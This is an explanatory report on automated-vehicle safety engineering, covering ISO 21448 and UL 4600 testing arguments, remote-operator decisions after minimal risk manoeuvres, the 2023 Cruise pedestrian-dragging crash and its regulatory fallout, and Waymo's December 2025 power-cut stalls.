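| Describe the function and its limits | Records that the car brakes for objects in its path, and that one camera image may not reveal an object's height |
| Identify hazards | Lists hard braking for nothing, since a motorcyclist behind may hit the car, and sets a tolerable rate |
| Find weaknesses and triggers | Traces the braking to the detector's scores, and lists low sun, trees, poles and fresh tar as triggers |
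| Change the design | Adds a lidar check, slows gently until the check is complete, or excludes certain roads or hours |
| Test known scenarios | Drives past real and simulated shadows at many sun angles and speeds |
| Look for unknown scenarios | Drives long distances on ordinary roads and investigates every unneeded braking |
| Decide on release | Compares the remaining risk with the tolerable rate |
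| Monitor cars in use | Collects incidents and repeats the analysis when a new trigger appears |

The company also has to check whether each change could cause the opposite error. A higher confidence threshold could make the car miss a person lying on the road, and Uber's one-second action suppression delayed necessary braking as well as unneeded braking.

ISO 21448 leaves the company to choose a tolerable injury rate, defend it and work out how much testing would support it. Suppose the company tolerates one injury from unneeded hard braking per 100 million kilometres. Suppose a vehicle is close behind in one in five of these braking events, hits the car in one in ten of those cases, and causes an injury in one in four collisions. One unneeded braking in 200 then causes an injury, so the car may brake hard unnecessarily at most once every 500,000 kilometres on average. If its test cars drive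 1.5 million kilometres without doing so, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that it has met the target.

If gentle slowing means that a close follower hits the car only once in 200 cases, the tolerable rate rises sharply to one event every 25,000 kilometres, and 75,000 kilometres of driving without an event would be enough evidence.

Missed obstacles are much harder to rule out. If half of them led to an injury, the same tolerance would allow one miss per 50 million kilometres, and the company would need to drive 150 million kilometres without a miss. A hundred test cars that each drove 300 kilometres a day would finish the test for hard braking in 50 days and the test for missed obstacles in almost 14 years. Companies supplement road testing with simulation and staged tests, but those contain only situations that someone has thought of. Each change to the software also weakens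 the evidence collected before it. A company that improves what it can measure may therefore reduce false alarms but increase misses, which it has little chance of observing.

### The evidence a company has to give

UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The American safety organisation UL first published it in 2020. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists many topics that the argument must cover, including objects that perception misses and false detections of objects that aren't there, but it doesn't prescribe particular sensors or a pass mark.

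For the shadow, the company might claim that braking for shadows does not create an unreasonable risk. It would support this with the test results and would have to address reasons for doubt, such as all its test driving having taken place in summer. UL 4600 also calls for indicators that show whether the argument still holds after release. One could be the number of unneeded hard brakings per million kilometres. If the company had argued for no more than two and the fleet recorded nine, the claim would have failed even if nobody had been hurt.

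The weakness of a safety case is that its quality depends on the people who write and review it. The company knows its system best and has the strongest interest in a favourable conclusion. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment, but two competent assessors could still disagree about whether a summer of testing is enough.

In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) point out that complex systems make the safety argument itself uncertain, particularly for the risks that ISO 21448 covers. Besides the car missing an object, the engineers may have missed a condition that triggers unsafe behavior. Burton and McDermid propose managing and regulating such systems so that the remaining risk stays acceptable while work continues to reduce the uncertainty.

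In December 2024, ISO added a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, the specification relies mainly on uncertainty estimates to show that a perception network is working within its validated limits, and it introduces monitors for inputs unlike the training data. In August 2025, the testing company SGS-TÜV Saar awarded the carmaker Geely Auto the first certificate of compliance. The certificate covers Geely's development process, so it is not evidence of how well any particular car recognises unfamiliar objects.

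### After the car has stopped

Kröger and Brettin examine what happens next, for privately owned cars. They list 27 possible reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre:

| Group | Reasons | Examples that involve perception |
|---|---|---|
| Driving failures inside the ODD | 17 | Local fog, objects on the road, poor lane markings |
| Reaching or passing the ODD's limits | 4 | No reliable information from the sensors |
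| Unexpected or not considered in the design | 6 | Combinations of events that nobody imagined |

The list isn't meant to be complete, and some entries show how loosely people use the term. For example, an object on the road would often call for only a temporary stop under ISO 23793-1. The reason for a stop still matters, because it determines what has to change before the car can leave. A car stopped by fog has to wait for it to lift, while one with a failed power supply needs a mechanic.

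The person who decides is a remote operator, and the options are to leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or have it "limp" to a better place. To map these decisions, Kröger and Brettin drew scenario trees for five of the reasons. A scenario tree starts from a cause and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an outcome. For a car that has stopped in a motorway lane in fog, such a tree might run as follows:

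- Does the operator have a connection to the car? If not, somebody has to go there.
- Can the operator see the shoulder? The pictures come from the car's own cameras, so the fog may hide it from both of them.
- Is the shoulder free, and can the car still steer? If so, it can creep across.
- Has the fog lifted? If so, the car can consider rejoining the traffic.

The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people. They show which decisions can arise but not how often, because the branches have no probabilities. In most cases, the car could start the manoeuvre safely and reach a stop. In some, it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits. Many branches ended with the car returning to the road temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective system.

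Remote operators are better at resolving some kinds of uncertainty than others. An operator can probably recognise a shadow that confused the detector if the picture is clear, but adds little if the picture is poor. Kröger and Brettin also expect operators to make mistakes, since they may have to switch suddenly from long monotony to a difficult task, possibly while watching several cars.

The rules they compare give different answers about who may end the stop:

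| Rule | Condition for leaving the stop |
|---|---|
| ISO 23793-1 | A human must interact with the system |
| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles | The car's own checks, an operator, or both must confirm that the cause has gone |
| German rules | The operator checks and approves a manoeuvre that the car proposes, or suggests another if the car asks for one |
| Swiss rules | The operator approves a manoeuvre, but if the car cannot move off by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it |

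The EU wording appears to let a car clear itself to resume driving, which ISO 23793-1 does not allow. There are no detailed rules for returning the car to traffic, and the EU leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. Kröger and Brettin found no provision for a car whose fault nobody can fix on the spot, or for partial failures, such as the loss of backup power in a car that otherwise works.

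Rejoining fast traffic can be riskier than staying on the shoulder. A car that accelerates from the shoulder at 2.5 metres per second squared takes 11 seconds to reach 100 km/h. In that time, a vehicle approaching at 130 km/h gains almost 250 metres on it, so the operator needs a gap longer than 250 metres unless the other driver slows down. Kröger and Brettin accept that an operator may reasonably leave a working car on the shoulder for this reason.

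Kröger and Brettin see a strong incentive to move a car that has stopped in a motorway lane, but moving it has its own dangers. The operator's connection may drop halfway, a fault may pull the car into a faster lane, or other drivers may assume that the stationary car will stay where it is. The operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks. Kröger and Brettin suggest that companies could avoid some of these dilemmas by shrinking the operational design domain (ODD), so that a car drives only where a stop would end in an acceptable position. Applied strictly, this would exclude many bridges and tunnels that have no shoulder, even if the car could drive through them well.

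## A fallback that injured someone: the Cruise crash of October 2023

Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane if nobody is in the way. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over. The woman was underneath, and it dragged her about 6 metres.

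Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission after blacking out parts of Exponent's. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged them into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). He recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the most favourable light possible, which would make the faults they admit more credible.

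### The crash at 5th and Market Streets

The robotaxi, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, and a Nissan with a human driver was to its left. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated across the junction towards a crosswalk on the far side. A woman walked onto that crosswalk against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

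| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps on to the crosswalk | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 24 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking | 28 km/h |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software starts to lose track of her | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it | 30 km/h |
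| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 30 km/h |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It sets off to pull over | Up to 12 km/h |
| +5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and orders a stop | Slowing |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi came to rest with a tyre on at least one of the woman's legs. Emergency crews arrived within about eight minutes and asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still. Firefighters then lifted it to free her.

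### Whether the robotaxi could have avoided her

The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds. By 4.8 seconds before the impact, its forecasts of her path and the Nissan's were consistent with the two colliding. According to Exponent, the software checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, but not whether the two might conflict with each other, so the forecasts did not make the robotaxi slow down. It held its speed for about a second after the Nissan hit her, then sped up slightly.

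Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for more than doubling its speed earlier, while the woman was walking across its lane. It sped up because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. That prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care near a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to respond to the surprise that followed.

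Cruise wrote in a blog post that the robotaxi "unavoidably struck her" in the first impact. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it, but she landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had to respond instantly. It took about half a second to respond, and the car had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it reached her. An attentive human driver would typically need more than a second to react and another second to stop, and would probably have hit her too.

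Exponent goes further in its summary and suggests that the robotaxi might have hit her even if its software had reacted when the Nissan did. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment for braking. Koopman objects that Exponent compares the robotaxi with a superior machine in some passages and an ordinary driver in others, whichever favors Cruise. But he has the advantage of hindsight. A car that braked for every pedestrian standing in the next lane would brake often in San Francisco, though it would rarely need to brake if it did so only when another car hit someone beside it.

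The software handled uncertainty about what kind of object the woman was well. In the last second it recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently, but it detected that something was in the road ahead and braked. Uber's software in Tempe lost a pedestrian's tracking history each time her label changed. Cruise's software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a person when it chose its response to a collision, so the unstable label did not affect what the car did next, and its error was about where the woman was.

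### Front or side

After a collision, Cruise's software could order an emergency stop, which kept the car where it was, or a milder response called an outermost lane stop, which moved it out of traffic. The choice depended on the type of object, the part of the car it had hit and the estimated severity. Exponent reconstructed how the software came to choose the milder one:

1. The car's sensors registered a collision.
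2. To find out where the impact had occurred, the software looked up the positions of tracked objects just before it.
3. The woman was lying close to the bumper, and the lidars could see only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane.
4. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
5. A side impact counted as less severe than a frontal one, so the software ordered the outermost lane stop.

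The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so this order alone did not require it to move. But its digital map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, which led the software to calculate that the car had further to go. Exponent names the side-impact error as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car stopped.

Moving after a side impact makes some sense, because a person beside the car may be clear of its wheels, and leaving a traffic lane lowers the risk of a second crash. After a frontal impact, the person may be under the bumper. Whether the manoeuvre was safe therefore depended on the person's position, which the software had inferred from a view of one leg.

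The car kept recording signs that this was wrong. Its left front wheel ran over the woman and set off the anti-lock brakes. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. As the car dragged her, the resistance from her body made a wheel slip. About four seconds after the car set off, the accumulated difference between the left rear wheel and the others triggered what Cruise called a degraded state, and the software ordered a stop. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) in search of a place to pull over.

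A check on the car's own wheels ended the manoeuvre, with no help from the cameras or lidars. At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer worked out from data sent to the remote-assistance centre that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath, partly because the recording showed the car moving up and down.

### The recall

Exponent found no broken part and no code that failed to do what its designers intended. The crash exposed what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency. Cruise nevertheless recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless cars. A separate recall in 2024 concerned unneeded braking.

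Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as the car pulling over when it should stay put, which could happen after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in its path. Cruise updated the collision detection software and reported that, with the update, the robotaxi would have remained stationary on 2 October. The report does not explain the new rule. The update may have improved the estimate of where a person is, or made the car stay put whenever that estimate is doubtful. The second change would protect against more kinds of error.

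Cruise also estimated that the old software could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years. The company's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total when the crash happened. The chance of such a crash by then would have been about 39 per cent at a rate of one in 10 million miles and about 5 per cent at one in 100 million. The crash is therefore weak evidence that the true rate was closer to one in 10 million miles.

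The recall covered only what the car did after a collision and did not change how the software treated a pedestrian stranded in the next lane.

### What Cruise did not tell the regulators

Cruise also failed in its dealings with regulators, and this did at least as much as the crash to bring the company down. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before staff briefed officials on 3 October. According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff meant to play the full video and rely on it to show the dragging. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in several meetings, including those with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company also left it out of two written reports to NHTSA.

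The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to the broadcaster KQED, the department had found the cars unsafe and alleged that the company had misrepresented safety information, so the suspension was based on more than the pullover. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later, its chief executive resigned, and in December it cut 24 per cent of its staff.

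In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had meant to mislead regulators, a conclusion that now looks generous. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports (Associated Press). Two months later it admitted giving the agency a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation (Justice Department, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024).

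By January 2025 Cruise had ceased business. NHTSA had opened its own investigation into whether the cars took enough care around pedestrians, a broader question than the recall addressed. It closed the case because Cruise had recalled the software and no longer had any cars on public roads (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The agency had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five ended in a collision, three of them with injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person.

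### Moving without knowing where she was

Perception is especially difficult when a car hits a pedestrian, because the person may be too close for the lidars to detect and may move in ways that tracking software doesn't predict. Cruise's software nevertheless used its tracks from just before the impact to decide whether the car could safely move, so its choice of manoeuvre depended on the same perception that was in doubt.

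An emergency stop required the car only to brake and stay where it was, whereas pulling over was safe only if the software was right about the woman's position. Elsewhere in its design, Cruise accounted for this by having the car use simpler manoeuvres as it loses driving ability. A moderately impaired car pulls over, a more impaired one slows to a stop while avoiding places such as junctions, and one that has lost its main driving system stops quickly in its lane. But the response to a collision depended on how severe the software judged the impact to be, so a mistaken judgment could lead the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

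Exponent lists four places where the software could locate an impact: the front, the rear, the left side or the right side. It does not mention an "unknown" option, though the blacked-out passages may. If the software had been able to answer "front or side", the worst-case rule that Kiyani and colleagues analysed would have kept the car still, since dragging someone is far worse than blocking a lane for a while. The software's definite answer was wrong, and an undecided one would have been enough to act on, even though the car had to act within moments, which is when Manchingal and colleagues wanted a definite answer.

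Koopman draws a stricter rule from the crash: before a car moves again, the position of every vulnerable road user should be unambiguous, including anyone who might be under it. Otherwise, the car should wait for human help. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the pullover was already under way. Waiting for them would have kept the car in a city lane for a few more seconds at half past nine in the evening. Koopman suggests that public anger over robotaxis blocking streets may have led Cruise to favour a quick departure.

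It is less certain that the remote staff would have prevented the dragging. According to notes from Cruise's interviews, one operator saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and could see and hear the bumps, but Quinn Emanuel could not question the operators who gave these accounts. Remote staff also classed the crash as a minor collision that evening, and one Cruise employee planned to tell NHTSA that pulling over was allowed after a minor collision. An operator who shared that view might have approved the manoeuvre, so waiting for approval helps only if the operator has to check under the car, or at least knows to ask.

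Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what. This advantage over the self-driving car does not depend on eyesight.

### Where staying put is worse

If the car had stayed still after the collision until a person had checked, this woman would have been spared much of her injury. But staying still after every collision would sometimes be wrong, for example if the car had stopped on a railway crossing.

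To keep the comparison simple, treat driving over a trapped person and being hit while stationary as equally bad. Waiting is then better if the chance that someone is under the car is greater than the chance of being hit during the wait. These invented figures are for a wait of one minute:

| Where the car has stopped | Chance of being hit during the wait |
|---|---|
| City street | 1 in 30,000 |
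| Motorway lane | 1 in 3,000 |
| Railway crossing with six trains an hour | 1 in 10 |

A car that has hit something it cannot locate could hardly be sure enough that nobody is underneath to justify moving on a city street, or even on a motorway. On the rail crossing, moving is better unless the chance that someone is underneath is above 10 per cent. If a train came, it would also hit anyone under the car, so waiting would not protect them.

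A car that has to move can do so slowly, in case it is wrong about its surroundings. At 2 km/h, the robotaxi would have travelled a little over 2 metres in the four seconds before the wheel check stopped it, instead of about 6 metres in all. It would have stopped even sooner if its software had treated the first sign of resistance as a possible person. Even a slow drag can cause terrible injuries, so on an ordinary street it is better to wait, and to move slowly only when staying is more dangerous.

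Staying still can also endanger people who had nothing to do with the collision. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a car that stops and stays put to avoid a crash may hold up an ambulance or a fire engine. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collect reports of robotaxis holding up emergency vehicles. In most of these cases the car stopped because it could not cope with a scene, so they are a weaker argument for moving a car that has just hit someone.

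An exception for railway crossings would require the car to detect reliably when it is on one. Cameras can help, but smoke, darkness or collision damage may prevent them from detecting the rails, and the car would then depend on its map. In the San Francisco crash, the map was wrong about the edge of the lane the robotaxi was stopped in.

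## Stopping and asking a remote human: the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions to wait for a remote human to confirm that they could cross. The answers came slowly, and the stationary cars held up buses, fire crews and an ambulance. Cruise's robotaxi, by contrast, had set off with a woman underneath it before its remote staff could look at the scene.

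### Advice and remote driving

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. His office published the replies, including letters from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and the driverless lorry developer Aurora (2026).

Waymo's cars start the exchange by sending a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the car could confidently proceed without it. Some requests are minor, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle. Each request goes to an agent certified for that task, who answers it and then takes the next one from any car in the fleet. Nobody watches a particular car between requests. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what its software plans to do next.

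Waymo's software compares an agent's advice with what the car's sensors detect and can delay or reject the advice. In one of Waymo's published examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter that route.

Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take over a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h) and then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a similar tool for cars that have stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can make the car move off the lane at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

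The car can reject remote advice, but this protects against some mistakes better than others. It can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. It is poorly placed to reject a wrong answer to a question its own software could not settle. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant had given the car incorrect information.

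### How many people answer, and how quickly

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026. Its fleet had about 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each agent. About half the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. They can serve the whole fleet because requests normally come at different times and the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

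The companies' replies mix two kinds of delay. One is latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote human. Waymo's median is about 150 milliseconds one way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported 100 to 140 milliseconds on average and 500 at worst. The senator's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time, so a remote driver would be steering from an outdated image. The same delay hardly matters for a stationary car waiting for advice.

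The other delay is the total time from request to answer, including any wait for a free agent. Waymo put the average at "a matter of seconds" and gave no worst case. None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars need help.

### Why a dark traffic light leads to a request

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. In some cases the car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. Waymo adopted this check in its early days out of caution, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

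Waymo hasn't published exactly what the software is uncertain about at that moment, but it could plausibly be whether the light is really off. Glare, dirt or a lorry can hide a lit lamp from a camera, and a car that treated a red light as a dark one might stop, take its turn and drive through the red.

That doubt is more serious when the neighbourhood has power. Suppose the software recognises 99 per cent of dark lights and wrongly reports one lit light in 10,000 as dark. On an ordinary day, with one light in 2,000 out of order, about one in six reports of a dark light would be wrong. During a power cut that had darkened nine lights in ten, only about one report in 89,000 would be wrong. The camera image could be identical in both cases, so a car with no information about the power cut would ask about thousands of lights that were almost certainly dark.

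### How the requests piled up

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry paying passengers. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. Some traffic lights went dark as early as noon, and the cars handled them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual number, and answers took longer. The sun set shortly before five that day, which may have made unlit traffic lights harder to recognise, but Waymo gave no reason for the timing.

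If 20 remote agents each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 a minute. If 50 requests a minute arrive, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes. Even if requests then drop to 35 a minute, the agents need another hour to clear the queue.

Waymo's published figures do not fully explain its backlog. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. Spread evenly over six hours, that is about 20 a minute, while 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request could have answered 140 requests a minute. So either far fewer agents were available, or each request took much longer, or the requests came in a short burst. Cars stuck in the resulting traffic may also have sent requests about other things. Waymo has not said how many agents were working that evening.

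Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile phone networks, so the cars may have lost contact with their remote staff. Waymo instead blames the number of requests the cars sent to those staff. Its cars look for a place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection, but a car that was connected and still waiting for an answer had no such reason to leave the junction.

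At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up parking the cars or returning them to their depots. Service resumed the next day. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, said the disruption looked like an "operational management failure". Waymo could have known by mid-afternoon that much of the city had no power, and its cars were already returning to depots at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost electricity.

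### Where the cars stopped and whom they blocked

The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car is stopped for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these events in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., or nearly two per car. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo says that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, and that some of the cars its staff retrieved had already parked out of the way.

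Some accounts confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

The city's records come from emergency calls and dispatch logs. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well, gives enough times to set them beside Waymo's account:

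| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo's cars meet the first dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the power cut and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise sharply |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for a call near 7th Street, and a stationary Waymo car blocks its way |
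| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first ring Waymo's hotline about the ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher rings Waymo because one of its cars is blocking a second fire crew there |
| 5:53 p.m. | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
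| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that day |

The reports peaked after the suspension. Cars already on the road still had to reach a depot or a parking space, often passing more dark traffic lights, and the queue of requests would have taken time to clear.

The city identified 42 separate incidents with robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked city buses or trams, one of which waited 41 minutes. SFMTA considers the list incomplete because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also concedes that it cannot use its records to separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the power cut, and that most of the day's 3,978 emergency calls were unrelated to robotaxis.

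The hotline failed along with the remote assistance. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes. In a similar incident on 8 June 2025, five calls totalling 38 minutes brought no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

Waymo says emergency crews had to move its cars themselves in two cases, while the city still says there were at least four. A two-minute stop and a two-hour stop count equally in the total of 1,593. The length of the stops would be the best measure of the harm, but nobody outside Waymo and the commission can check it.

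### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo can now mark an area as having no power. In the invented example, that alone reduces the share of wrong reports from one in six to one in 89,000, so the cars can cross without asking. Somebody has to remove the mark once the lights come back, because a car relying on an outdated mark might treat a hidden red light as a dark one. Waymo also set up an alert to tell its staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase.

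At a hearing before the city's supervisors in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described better training for its hotline staff and a way to prioritise problems. It would not say how many extra staff it had for emergencies or how long its cars had blocked traffic. It had previously withheld the number of stops as well. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative had told the commission in January of only a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed emergency vehicles. The company published the total three weeks later.

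California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether self-driving cars may drive on public roads, adopted new rules in spring 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local officials can send an electronic order to keep robotaxis out of an area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). A company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*).

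These provisions would have helped the dispatcher on hold, but they govern how fast a company answers firefighters, not how fast it answers its own cars. The bill announced by Senator Edward J. Markey's office would set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications, latency and reporting. The office does not list staffing levels or waiting times among these standards, even though the cars in San Francisco waited for minutes and Waymo's median latency is about a quarter of a second even for its centres abroad.

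San Francisco asked the state to go further by having companies write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, test the plans in exercises with the city and share data on long stops. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current proceeding needed to address. In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

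According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo tracked a heavy rainstorm in advance, reduced its fleet and paused the service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere. Far fewer cars had problems than in the December 2025 power cut, but a forecast storm is easier to prepare for than a substation fire.

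### Other stops that blocked the road

Tandon and colleagues collected public reports of robotaxis and one delivery robot that got in the way or ignored people directing traffic. They sorted 11 entries by the part of the driving software that they think failed:

| Part that failed | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | About ten robotaxis stop together in North Beach, San Francisco (2023) |
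| Planning | 1 | Cars pull over in an Austin storm and partly block traffic, including at a ramp (2024) |
| Perception | 1 | Cars drive through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines |
| Control and planning | 3 | Cars make unplanned stops in front of buses and trams |
| Perception and planning | 2 | A car stops near a mass shooting in Austin (2026) |
| Perception and control | 2 | A car drives away from police officers during a traffic stop |

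Seven of the entries concern vehicles that stopped in a bad place. The other four, including the Cruise crash, concern cars that moved when they should have stayed still. A rule requiring cars to stop less often would therefore make some of these cases worse.

In the Austin case, on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the path of an ambulance on its way to a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. An emergency worker had to steer the car away by hand. Tandon and colleagues recommend software that recognises emergency workers, follows their gestures and spoken instructions, and keeps a route clear for ambulances. Such software would also have helped in December, when police officers directed traffic at some San Francisco junctions, but it would not have shortened the queue for remote agents.

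The researchers did not have the cars' logs, so they sorted the cases using press and official reports. The result can be uncertain, as in the North Beach case. Tandon and colleagues classify it as a control failure and suggest that the cars should have pulled over before stopping. Koopman and Widen refer to another explanation, that a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile phone network and the cars had lost their connection. If so, the cause was outside the driving software.

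The collection also does not give the number of kilometres or trips behind its 11 entries, and some entries cover many separate events. It can therefore show what kinds of trouble occur, but not how often, or whether human drivers block ambulances more or less often than self-driving cars do.

### Can a stationary car be unsafe?

Koopman and Widen argue that the industry's definitions of safety make it easy to overlook such cases. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of injury to people caused by a malfunction. A robotaxi that stops because it is unsure and waits for someone to answer has not malfunctioned or hit anyone, so an engineer could correctly conclude that it is safe under these definitions even if it is blocking an ambulance.

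ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction but, in Koopman and Widen's reading, still assumes that most harm will come from crashes. UL 4600 goes further and counts property damage as a loss.

They propose to widen the definition of loss to any adverse outcome, including harm to the rest of society. Safety would then mean meeting a set of constraints, only one of which would be a low crash risk. One constraint might require a car to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is near, whatever collision risk the software calculates. Another might require it to avoid a street where a robotaxi is already stuck, so that stranded cars do not accumulate there.

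The old definition could already be read to cover the ambulance case, because a patient who dies during the delay has suffered harm. Koopman and Widen answer that the wording should still be explicit, because companies have an incentive to read a standard in whichever way makes compliance cheapest. Waymo's position before the commission gives their answer some support.

Fixed constraints can conflict. A car that had just hit someone and then left its lane to make way for a fire engine could repeat the Cruise crash. Koopman and Widen also want a car to know where an injured pedestrian is before it moves, so somebody has to rank the two constraints. Their definition of risk depends on how much each loss matters to the people affected, and they do not say who decides this when a city and a company disagree.

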